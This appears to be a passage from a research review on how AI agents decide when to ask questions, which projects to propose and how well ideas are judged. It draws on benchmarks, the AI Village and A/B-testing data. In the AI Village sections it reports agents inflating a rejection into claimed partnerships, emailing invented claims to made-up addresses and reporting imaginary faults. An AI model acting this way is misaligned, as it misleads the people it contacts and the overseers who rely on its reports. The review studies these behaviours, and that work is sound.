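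In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask better questions. They first used 700 shortened bug reports to estimate which missing information did the most harm. An agent fixed 43.8% of the bugs when given the full reports and 23.7% when given the shortened ones. Error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, seemed to matter most, although the estimates for different kinds of information overlap.

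They turned these findings into a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training strengthens those that score well. The reward for a set of questions is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{varied}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}}\right).$$

The first term is the share of questions that the shortened report does not already answer. The second falls when the model repeats itself or asks generic questions that would fit any bug. The third is the share of questions whose answers appear in the full report, which stands in for what a real user would know. The last gives more weight to questions about the kinds of information that mattered most. The checks run in this order, and a set of questions that fails one gets no reward, so the model can't score on the third term by asking for facts it already had.

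The trained model is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters. It wrote questions about 250 shortened bug reports, and a second model tried to fix the bugs using the answers. The second model fixed 22.4% of the bugs without any questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions, 36.8% with the trained model's questions, and 41.6% with the full reports. The trained model's lead over GPT-5 was only three bugs, so the two performed about equally well, but the trained model asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

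When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions at all. Removing the reward for relevance lowered it to 32.0%. But training made the questions only slightly more answerable, as 37% of the trained model's questions had an answer in the full report, about the same as for GPT-5. The gain in efficiency came mainly from asking about more important things. The trained model asked about error information in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

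### When to ask and when to assume

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's default assumption is wrong, $L$ the cost of redoing the work if it is, and $c$ the cost of interrupting someone. Assuming costs $pL$ on average, and asking costs $c$, provided the person knows the answer. The agent should therefore ask when

$$p \times L > c.$$

Suppose the agent's default is to text the knitting group every week, but there is a 30% chance that the manager wants one message a term. Changing this later would take four hours because reminders would have to be stored differently. Interrupting the manager to ask takes a quarter of an hour. The expected rework is $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ hours, well above 0.25, so the agent should ask. Now suppose it plans to name the room in each message, with a 5% chance that the manager objects and an hour's work to change it. The expected rework is $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$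 hours, or three minutes, so the agent should go ahead without asking. In general, the agent should ask when the probability that its assumption is wrong exceeds $c/L$, where $c$ is the time an interruption takes and $L$ is the time the rework would take. This threshold is about 6% for the weekly messages and 25% for the room name.

Questions often fail to get a useful answer. If the probability of getting one is $a$, asking is worthwhile only when $a \times p \times L > c$. At the trained model's 37%, the question about weekly messages is still worth asking, because $0.37 \times 1.2 \approx 0.44$ hours, which is more than $c$. It would not be if $a$ fell below about 21%. The rule also supposes that somebody will notice and correct a wrong assumption. If nobody does, $L$ has to include the harm of leaving the mistake in place, which may be far greater than four hours of work.

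The best time to ask depends on what is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents the missing information at fixed points in their work. In one set of tasks, agents that did not know the goal succeeded 40% of the time, where success meant completing the task in at least one of three attempts. Learning the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, close to the 80% they achieved with complete instructions. Learning it halfway through gave only 44%, and by 70% of the way it no longer helped. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually. There were at most 28 cases for each kind of information, so the percentages are imprecise, but it makes sense that pursuing the wrong goal would spoil more of the work than using the wrong file.

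In a separate set of sessions, models could ask questions whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Going by the timings above, both averages are late for a question about the goal. Asking before looking at anything is also a mistake. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the databases, but only 11% from the task description alone. An agent should usually read widely first and ask before it has changed much.

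Applying the rule also requires an estimate of $p$. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate from 0 to 1 how uncertain a request leaves it about what the user wants, and requires it to ask if the rating reaches a set cutoff. A single cutoff implies the same ratio $c/L$ for every gap, so the agent must be just as uncertain before it asks about a four-hour mistake as about a one-minute one. ClarifyGPT, as *CONTRA* (2026) describes it, writes several programs from the same request, runs them on the same inputs and bases its questions on where they behave differently, so it does not rely on the model's opinion of its own uncertainty. This should work well unless all the programs share a wrong assumption, in which case they agree and ClarifyGPT asks nothing.

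Developers seem to have given $c$ less attention. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) compared five widely used coding agents and found no public documentation of a meaningful interruption cost for any of them. In the translation project described in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), each human intervention took about five minutes. If an interruption takes five minutes and a wrong guess would mean an hour of rework, the agent should ask whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds roughly 8%, not 25%. But if the manager is away until Monday and the agent cannot continue without her, the delay may matter much more than the five minutes.

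### Open-ended sessions at Anthropic

Evidence from real work is more favourable than most of the benchmarks. Anthropic reported a 76% success rate for May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier, on problems with no clear specification, where the engineer is not sure what the answer looks like. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction.

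Under this standard, the judge would probably record a success even if Claude assumed something wrong and the engineer did not notice during the session. Anthropic also warns that changes in the work people bring to Claude can move the rate in the short term. Engineers may also have learned which open-ended problems it handles well. These effects make the exact rate less reliable than its upward trend, but they seem unlikely to explain a rise of 50 points, especially since Anthropic reports that its staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less for a year.

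The 76% is consistent with the 9% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored on HiL-Bench's software tasks. Anthropic's example of an open-ended problem was a debugging flag that crashed its training jobs, which Claude could find and confirm in the cluster. HiL-Bench's annotators rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. The two results therefore suggest that Claude is much better at discovering facts about a system than at noticing when it needs a fact that only a person has, though neither result concerns the choice of a goal.

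### When nobody has decided

Ambig-SWE, ClarEval, HiL-Bench and *Asking What Matters* start with a complete description and remove part of it. SWE-Clar starts with requests that were already incomplete, but its simulated client answers from a full list of requirements, which GPT-6 Astra extracted from the original conversations and human reviewers checked. In all five, the agent's job is to recover a right answer that exists before it asks its first question.

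The researchers needed this setup to score the results. HiL-Bench accepted a gap only if it had a single unambiguous resolution. SWE-Clar left out design work that would have been hard to judge objectively, and used the final version where a client had changed their mind. But these choices remove much of what makes real requirements difficult. As Brooks observed, clients often cannot say what they want until they have tried some versions.

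The library's manager may never have thought about how many messages the knitters would tolerate. If so, the agent cannot estimate the chance that its default is wrong, because she does not have a preference yet. She might form one when she hears the question, or only after a term of complaints. Texting one group for a month may be more useful than pressing her for an answer. The agent would then be doing the work partly to find out what the requirement should be, and having to redo some of it would not mean that the agent should have asked first.

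Training on deleted details could even discourage the most useful questions. Suppose the agent asks what should happen to residents who have only a landline. If the manager had overlooked these residents, the question might change the whole project. But the reward in *Asking What Matters* would treat the question as unanswerable, because the original description doesn't answer it. A model trained this way would probably learn to prefer questions that people can answer at once over those that require them to make a decision.

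There is some evidence that agents can help people decide. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), an agent questioned programmers about design decisions as they worked. Some questions raised helpful ideas that the programmers had not considered, while others were irrelevant or too detailed. This qualitative observation does not show how often such questions improve the finished software. The programmers also already had a project, whereas the library may ask its agent what to build. In that case, the manager's replies can rule out projects that are too expensive or that she dislikes, but they cannot reveal needs that no one has stated.

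## Where an agent's project ideas come from

An agent has to look beyond the manager's answers to find a need that nobody has stated. The library's web server records every visit to the booking page, its inbox contains complaints, and the staff might let the agent interview residents or watch a morning's telephone bookings. The agent could also think of something to build without consulting any of these sources.

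### Evidence of what people need

Every kind of record leaves some people out. Suppose a thousand people open the booking page in a month and 400 leave when it asks for their card number. The log shows the agent where they left but not why. Some may have forgotten their number, and others may only have wanted to see whether a room was free. Complaints give reasons, but only from people who complain. Interviews can reach quieter residents, and watching somebody work can reveal problems that nobody would think to mention. For example, a librarian may have copied the paper diary into the booking program every evening for so long that she no longer considers it a problem. A blind resident who gave up on the booking page two years ago may appear in none of these records, so an agent that ranked needs by counting visits and complaints would put hers at zero.

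A proactive agent makes proposals without waiting for a request. It records events, such as page visits or keystrokes, infers what the person is trying to do and what is hindering them, and drafts something that might help. It then decides whether to show the draft, and it can use the person's reaction to adjust later proposals. Like Simon's program KEKADA, the agent can start from a surprise, such as a room that is booked every Thursday but never used.

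Keeping quiet is the hard part, because most events do not call for a proposal. Suppose the agent watches 200 events a day, and a librarian would welcome help with five of them. The agent catches 90% of those five but also speaks up at 10% of the other 195. It then makes 4.5 useful proposals a day and 19.5 useless ones, so about 81% of its proposals are false alarms. If $r$ is the share of events where help is welcome, $d$ the share of those that the agent catches, and $e$ the share of the other events at which it speaks up anyway, the share of false alarms among its proposals is

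$$F = \frac{e(1-r)}{dr + e(1-r)}.$$

Because $r$ is small, the agent can substantially lower $F$ only by making $e$ very small. To reach one false alarm per useful proposal, it would have to make proposals at no more than about 2.3% of the events where nobody wants help.

In *Proactive Agent* (2024), Lu, Yang and colleagues recorded people's activity on their computers and had models either propose a task after an event or propose nothing. A separate model, trained on people's reactions to earlier proposals, judged whether the user would have accepted. About 52% of GPT-4o's proposals were false alarms, as were about 50% of those from a small model the researchers trained on generated events. GPT-4o and the small model both offered help at nearly every event where it was welcome, probably because they proposed something almost every time.

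*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) tested a longer chain of work, in which the agent searched a simulated worker's documents for a problem that nobody had pointed out, identified the cause and chose an action to resolve it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, each getting the whole chain right 40% of the time. Newer models would probably score higher. But the researchers had planted the problems, so the score is weak evidence of how often an agent would report a problem in an office that had none.

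Agents can also misread evidence from real people. The research initiative AI Digest runs the AI Village, where agents from several companies have their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat. In October 2025 their goal was to reduce global poverty. They built a web page that checks which benefits a person can claim, and offered it to charities. Kozobarich, an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as "social proof" that the tool was useful and saved a note to mention it in future messages. They eventually told people that Heifer's staff used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. According to AI Digest's short summary of the project, no charity replied. On either account, the agents had no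 evidence that any charity wanted the tool.

The AI Village staff describe more of this outreach in their review of 2025. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting the benefits tool and a game. Most of the emails contained invented claims about partnerships or users, and only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. In December, when the staff asked for acts of kindness, the agents sent thank-you emails that some recipients regarded as spam. The agents also answered viewers' requests and gave technical support. The staff have since told the agents not to send unsolicited messages, which spares strangers unwanted email but makes it harder for an agent to ask them what they need.

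### Agents with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no users and told them in the prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Whenever an agent finished a response, the system restarted it and gave it that response as a private note to itself. The agent could save and search its notes and message an operator, who replied briefly but did not start conversations. It could not run code. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs by what the agent did.

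| Model | Produced a project | Ran experiments on itself | Theorised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All models | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One o3 run shows how an agent can get from nothing to a project. It set out to build a knowledge base and chose ant colonies as its topic. Ants mark good routes with scent, and computer scientists have copied this in algorithms for finding short paths. While considering how those algorithms fail, the agent proposed a negative scent to mark bad routes. It wrote out the algorithm, worked through the mathematics for a choice between two routes, planned an experiment and wrote a program to carry it out. It could not run the program, so it imagined the run, predicted that its method would fail less often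 than the standard one, and found four bugs. The work is coherent, but the agent could not check whether the method worked, whether somebody had already published it, or whether anyone had a use for it.

In other runs, the agents studied themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes instead, and it spent the last cycle designing a better prediction. A Claude Opus 4.1 agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship once every plank has been replaced, and applied it to itself.

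In 11 of the 18 runs, the agent turned inward like this. The agents had no files or users to look at, and the prompt described them as "task-free" and designed for "continuous exploration", so they had little to work with besides their own situation. The operator could reinforce this focus. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the point was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it.

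However, every model received the same prompt, and GPT-5 and o3 always produced a project while Opus 4.1 never did, so something about the models must account for the difference. Szeider suggests that OpenAI's two models have a strong bias from training towards completing tasks and producing deliverables. The consistency is weaker evidence than it looks in the table, though, because Szeider set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, between 0 and 0.2. Three runs of one model from the same prompt are unlikely to diverge much at such low settings, so they count for less than three independent trials.

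In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) describe an agent that could read, write and list files and run code. Before each run it used a memory file to propose a task, and afterwards it chose what to save. It ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. Over several runs in which it chose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square or perfect numbers.

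The agent solved these tasks very well. They are standard exercises for people learning to program and, as Nachkov and colleagues point out, they are common in training data. Each also has a definite right answer, so the tasks the agent chose freely looked much like the ones people normally set for such models.

The agent repeated some tasks because it had failed to record them after finishing, or had recorded the answer without the task. Its tasks were most varied when the prompt told it to save the task, its actions and the outcome together. The agent did not look through the files around it unless the prompt encouraged exploration, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. When a person asked for something more novel, the next run's tasks improved, but the agent did not save the advice and soon lost it. Nachkov and colleagues describe these behaviours but do not report how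 often they occurred.

### Free weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village is closer to a real workplace. It started in April 2025 with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 agents working eight. The staff normally set the goal, but every few weeks they let the agents choose. According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, the staff send a message at the start and perhaps one to four more during the week. Kozobarich explains that every session opens with a prompt containing a description of the village, recent chat and the agent's own memory file. The agent updates this file after 40 actions and condenses it when it gets too long.

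Most public information about these weeks comes from summaries written by Claude models, with a warning that they may contain mistakes. The summaries do contain some. For example, AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, which covers a free week in August 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4 made a 512 tile in the number game 2048 and later celebrated its first 128 tile, which a player has to make before reaching 512. The staff's opening messages, which most of the pages reproduce in full, are more reliable. Kozobarich also mentions some of the same projects, so the kinds of projects agents chose are better established than the numbers.

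In that August week, the agents mostly continued their earlier work. The previous goal had been to complete as many games as possible, and two Claude agents kept playing 2048 and Sudoku. OpenAI's o3 kept searching for a spreadsheet it had spent the games week looking for. When the staff replied that the spreadsheet had never existed, o3 created a "reconstructed" version for the others to fill in from memory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an eight-article newsletter about AI. Several agents spent much of the week documenting supposed faults in their computers, most of which were probably their own misplaced clicks.

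For a week in October when agents in the AI Village chose their own goals, the staff ruled out documents, spreadsheets and bug reports. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes the more varied projects that followed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote programs that draw pictures, o3 worked on a bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compiled a news digest. But by the third day Claude Opus 4.1 had gone back to documents, writing a framework for governing AI and a retrospective on the village's first 190 days.

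In December, the staff asked each agent to do something entirely new, and mentioned that people had emailed some of the agents and hoped for a reply. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), two Claude agents began writing to people about philosophy, and DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard of activity in the village. Two Gemini agents went back to cataloguing computer faults. On the second day, a staff member told them that the cause was nearly always their own incorrect input, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then abandoned the catalogue as a waste of time.

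The agents produced far more in the free week of February 2026, and much of it was about the village. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) and a second summary, AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026), both report that the agents compiled a timeline of 487 events from the village's history. The agents also built a browsable site for the timeline and a diagram of which agents had worked together, and wrote an operations handbook of 46 sections. Both summaries report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays on the problems of groups of AI agents in a single day, but the daily counts in the second summary show 24 essays on one day and 28 on the next. The summaries differ on who built the diagram and how fast the timeline grew.

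Sonnet 4.6 observed in essay 30 that the village needed a synthesis more than another essay. It then wrote 22 more essays, and acknowledged in the last one that it was synthesising a series it had mostly not read. Kozobarich describes the same pattern throughout the village's existence, with agents writing histories that no one reads and guides that they do not show to newcomers.

Some of the February projects were for outsiders. Claude Opus 4.6 made templates for people who want to organise a community clean-up, and GPT-5 published a program that checks calendar files for errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to email 34 volunteers from an earlier park clean-up, but the list of addresses did not exist and its account could not send mail outside the village.

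By the middle of 2026, the staff had divided the agents between two chat rooms, #best and #rest, and sometimes gave only the #rest agents a free choice. AI Digest's *Compete to be the best AI Assistant!* (2026) says the #rest agents pursued individual goals in the week of 29 June. Claude Opus 4.7 reported writing 1,000 short essays in one working day, about one every 27 seconds. GLM-5.2 built a site that pairs Chinese proverbs with counterparts from other cultures, and expanded it from 20 entries to more than 800 in a day. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made a collection of simulated creatures, one for each agent in the village. Other agents played old text adventures, as they had two weeks earlier when the staff told them to beat as many games as they could.

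### Why so many of the ideas are alike

Training examples are a good explanation for Qwen's calculators and password generators. They may also explain why unrelated models tend to produce the same ideas. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Across a wide range of open-ended requests, individual models repeated themselves, and models from different companies gave very similar answers. Project ideas appear to cluster as well. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a model generate 4,000 ideas on a research topic, and only about 200 remained after they removed duplicates.

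Suppose a model that knows nothing about the library except that it lends out rooms suggests text reminders half the time, an accessible booking page 30% of the time, a waiting list 15% of the time, and something else the remaining 5%. Two independent runs would both choose the same one of the three common projects with probability

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.36,$$

and ten runs would have only a $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ chance of producing even one idea outside them. If the model kept a record of its proposals, it could exclude the three common ones and would have to move on to something else. Asking ten different models would help much less if all ten had learned roughly the same probabilities.

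The projects that a model suggests most readily may be good ideas, but they may also be the ones that the library has least reason to build. Text reminders come up often because many organisations have needed them, and this library may need them too. Because the need is common, though, somebody probably sells a program that sends them, and Brooks advised buying software instead of building it.

Agents in a group also copy one another. On the first full day of the February week, about nine agents started on the same small piece of code for displaying safety rules. In August 2025, some agents spent a short holiday on the Global Data Mosaic, a project that grew out of a brainstorm about a tool for asking humans to do things in the physical world. Kozobarich describes how, in five minutes, one agent suggested a scavenger hunt and the others added time capsules, environmental sensors, QR codes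 and an activation that would follow the sun across 24 time zones, praising each addition. According to AI Digest, the agents then tried for two days to share a working link to the project's form, without success.

Separating the agents does not necessarily make them consider more options. When the AI Village staff repeated a game-playing contest, this time without letting the agents share information, each one stuck with the first game it found.

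Training cannot explain why so many village projects are about the village, because hardly any of the models' training text can have been about it. Prompts and memory explain this better. The February opening message announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the longest-serving agent, would retire that week after 293 days. It also urged the agents to keep performing actions and not to sleep, wait or monitor. Farewells, archives and a great many essays are reasonable responses to that message. The changes between August and October 2025 also suggest that instructions matter, but the comparison is not clean because some of the models had changed too. TerraLingua, a separate simulation that Kozobarich describes, provides better evidence because its researchers deliberately varied the instructions. When they encouraged agents to be creative, the agents made more new things at first but neglected basic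 activities such as gathering resources.

An agent's memory file is full of its previous work, so continuing that work is the easiest thing to propose. This fits the games that outlasted two assigned goals, o3's search for its spreadsheet, and the clean-up templates, which came just after the agents had organised a park clean-up. Qwen repeated tasks it had failed to record, whereas the village agents often remembered their earlier work and continued it. A better memory would have prevented most of Qwen's repeats, but it might make agents more likely to continue old work.

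The lack of users probably matters most. The agents often responded when people gave them something to respond to. In December, the possibility that emails were waiting led agents to correspond, and one message from the staff stopped them from cataloguing imaginary faults. From July to November 2026, the staff gave almost every agent a different goal. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) reports that a human named George moved Claude Opus 5 from word puzzles to mathematics in late July. The agent had disproved seven conjectures by that evening and about 480 by 6 November, though it also had to retract 15 claims. Mathematics gave it a large supply of problems with clear tests, so these results do not reflect success at choosing projects. Still, George's one suggestion led to more checkable results than the agents had produced in any of their free weeks.

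Free choice does not explain all of the excessive output in the same four months. GLM-5.2 had an assigned goal and still produced an atlas of more than 81,000 "patterns" of wellbeing, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 published 122,729 pages on animal welfare. An agent with no users to tell it when to stop can produce pages indefinitely, whether or not it chose the subject.

Aiming a project at other people doesn't ensure that anyone will use it, either. In June 2026, the staff asked the #best agents to reduce global suffering as much as they could. The agents had a first-aid website running within 11 minutes, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026), and expanded it to 14 topics over the week. When a staff member had them reassess every hour whether their approach was working, they all reported a measured reach of about zero. People need first-aid advice, but established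 organisations already publish good advice, and the agents had no evidence that anyone needed another source.

The size and age of the models explain less. Qwen3-4B is tiny compared with o3, and its projects were simpler, but o3's ant algorithm had no more users than Qwen's leap-year checker. Despite its long time horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 spent much of its free week building the village's handbook and timeline. Newer models may choose better. GPT-6.1 Sol arrived in the village in September 2026 without a goal, began by rigorously reviewing other agents' work, and then took on a weather forecast. This is only one agent, described in a machine-written summary, but its choice to review work is interesting because the other agents' mistakes created a real need that it could observe directly.

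Separating these causes would require running many copies of one model, varying whether each copy has months of village memory and whether it has an inbox of real requests. The village runs only one copy of each model, with one memory, so this comparison isn't possible there. Its staff describe what happens in the village as proof that a behaviour can occur, not as a controlled measurement.

For the library, it would make sense to give the model evidence of how the place works before asking it for ideas. Otherwise, it will suggest much the same projects to every library in the country. No model could guess from its training data that this library keeps telephone bookings in a paper diary, which somebody types up every evening. An agent that had watched the librarian do this could propose a short form for entering bookings during the call. That might save her half an hour a day and would remove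 one cause of the double bookings.

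## Choosing which project is worth building

By now the agent may have ten ideas for the library, including the telephone form, text reminders and an accessible booking page, but the library can afford only one. Agents make this problem more common because they produce ideas easily. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with highly capable models, now come up with far more ideas, initiatives and tools than the company can pursue.

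### Better judgement or more ideas

The agent can't know in advance what each project would be worth, so it has to estimate. Let $n$ be the number of projects and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their true values, which measures how spread out they are. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the agent's estimates and the true values. It is 1 if the estimates put the projects in the right order with the right relative distances between them, and 0 if the estimates contain no information.

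If values and estimates both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a project whose estimate is $z$ standard deviations above average has an expected true value $\rho \sigma z$ above average. The highest of $n$ estimates is typically $m(n)$ standard deviations above average, where $m$ is about 1.54 for ten projects, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. By picking the project that looks best, the agent therefore expects to beat the average project by

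$$\rho \times \sigma \times m(n).$$

| | 10 ideas | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho = 0.2$ | 0.31σ | 0.50σ | 0.65σ |
| $\rho = 0.4$ | 0.62σ | 1.00σ | 1.30σ |
| $\rho = 0.6$ | 0.92σ | 1.50σ | 1.94σ |

An agent with ten ideas and a correlation of 0.6 does better than one with a thousand ideas and a correlation of 0.2. The gain rises in proportion to $\rho$ but very slowly with $n$, so a small improvement in judgement can make up for having far fewer ideas. For example, about 40 ideas at a correlation of 0.3 give the same 0.65σ as a thousand ideas at 0.2.

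*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses a similar model to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists became able to make and screen candidates far faster. Scannell and Bosley found that when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a laboratory test and the outcome in patients can offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in the number of candidates screened. They suggest that the industry had already developed drugs for the diseases it had good tests for, and was screening more candidates with worse tests.

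$\rho$ can also determine whether the library's agent should build anything. Suppose the average idea would lose the library £500 after paying for the work, and $\sigma$ is £1,000. Choosing among ten ideas with $\rho = 0.6$ gives an expected gain of about £420, and choosing among a thousand with $\rho = 0.2$ gives about £150. With ten ideas and $\rho = 0.2$, even the best-looking project would lose about £190 on average, so the agent should build nothing.

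The project that looks best will also usually be worth less than estimated. If the estimates vary as widely as the true values and have a correlation of 0.2 with them, the best-looking of a thousand ideas appears 3.24σ better than average but turns out to be 0.65σ better. The more ideas the agent compares, the more it favours projects whose value it has overestimated.

The table overstates the benefit of generating many ideas because it treats each idea as an independent draw from the same distribution. Removing duplicates left Si, Yang and Hashimoto with only about 200 of their 4,000 research ideas, which reduces $m$ from about 3.6 to 2.75. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) also raises the possibility that the average quality of ideas falls when a company tests ten times as many.

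Assuming a normal distribution, on the other hand, may understate the value of having many ideas. Under a bell curve, the best of a thousand projects is only about three standard deviations above average, but a few pieces of software may be worth more than all the rest combined. In an extreme case, one idea in a thousand has all the value. An agent with ten of those ideas, chosen at random, would have the valuable one only 1% of the time, so it would almost always fail even with perfect judgement. Now suppose an agent has all thousand ideas but can tell only that the valuable one is in its top 20. It would succeed 5% of the time if it picked one of the 20 at random, and every time if it could try all 20.

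Azevedo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about product experiments in 2020. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) summarises their result as saying that a company should test many ideas on relatively small samples of users, instead of a few ideas on large ones, if the value of ideas is fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Good judgement still helps in this case, but mostly for shortlisting ideas to test.

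### How often people choose well

Companies with many users can check their choices with A/B tests. They randomly give some users a changed product and others the old one, then compare a measure such as clicks or purchases. Kohavi (2012) reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they targeted. According to Dmitriev (2016), another third made no significant difference and the remaining third made things worse.

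Ideas succeed less often in products that people have already improved for years. Bing (2013) reports a lower success rate for its search engine than for Microsoft as a whole, and GrowthBook's *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long-Term Growth* puts Bing's rate at 15%. When Kohavi later worked on search at Airbnb, 20 of 250 ideas (8%) succeeded, according to AB Tasty's *1000 Experiments Club*. GrowthBook gives a rate of about 10% for Booking.com, Netflix and Google Ads.

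Some of these figures are imprecise. Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) presents the Netflix figure as Netflix's belief that 90% of its ideas are wrong, and says that up to 96.1% of Google's ideas bring no gain. Kohavi quotes a different figure for Google, that about 10% of some 12,000 experiments in 2009 led to business changes. GrowthBook and AB Tasty also sell testing software, so they benefit if companies distrust their own intuition. Still, in all the reports, most ideas bring no measurable gain, even though a team believed in each one enough to build it.

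Teams with a low success rate can still be choosing better than chance. If 2% of all possible changes would help and 10% of the changes a team picks do, the team is finding helpful changes five times as often as random choice would. Nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the success rates alone, because companies don't usually test the ideas they reject. A test can also miss a small but real gain. For a fair comparison with people, an agent would have to choose from the same list of ideas for the same product.

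*Squoosh Bench* (2026) measures how well language models predict the results of 318 past website tests. In each test, the changed page won, the original page won, or neither clearly won. Three general models predicted the right outcome 51% to 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always choosing the changed page. A specialised model scored 84%, but the company that built it also made the benchmark. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored lowest, gave a consistent answer on only 53% of the tests when the researchers swapped the order of the pages.

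The 43% is well above the success rates that the large companies report, so the collection probably overrepresents successful changes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) warns that this bias can make useless predictions look accurate. In some published catalogues of A/B tests, a system that always prefers the changed page would be right about 75% to 85% of the time, even though it would recommend that the library build every idea on its list.

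### Good ideas that people carried out

In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, experts rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers, but nobody had tried the ideas. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigning them at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it, which other experts reviewed. Neither group was told where the ideas came from.

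| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas finished slightly behind, but with so few projects, that difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that they lost their original lead.

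Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that success was hard to predict. After the experiments, reviewers could see whether the method beat simpler ones, how much computing it used and which comparisons were missing. The AI ideas also tended to involve more work than anyone could do in three months. Six included having people rate the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic ratings to save time and money. When Si and colleagues repeated their analysis without these six, scores still dropped significantly more for the AI ideas.

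The way the model chose its ideas may explain some of the drop. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system ranked them in a tournament. A system that picks the top-ranked ideas from a large pool will pick many that only look good, unless its ranking closely matches how well the ideas work.

Si and colleagues also correlated the scores from before and after the experiments, which gives a rough estimate of $\rho$ for expert reviewers. For the overall score, the correlation was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement it was 0.21 and −0.32, so the AI ideas that experts found most exciting tended to do worse. With only 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, the true correlations could easily be 0.4 higher or lower, and disagreement among reviewers would push the measured correlations towards zero. But if 0.16 is about right, experts who picked the proposal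 they rated highest out of ten would gain only about a quarter of σ.

The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and they came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Newer models may propose better ideas. The weakness of old models is a less plausible explanation for the low correlation for human ideas, since experts wrote and rated those ideas.

### Predicting which of two ideas will work

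Comparing two ideas is easier than putting a value on one. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave experts and models pairs of research ideas and asked which had performed better in published experiments. Five experts voted on each of 45 pairs in their field, and the majority was right on 48.9%, about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on past results and connected to a paper search got 64.4% right, or seven more pairs than the experts. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, which covers more fields, the trained system scored 77%.

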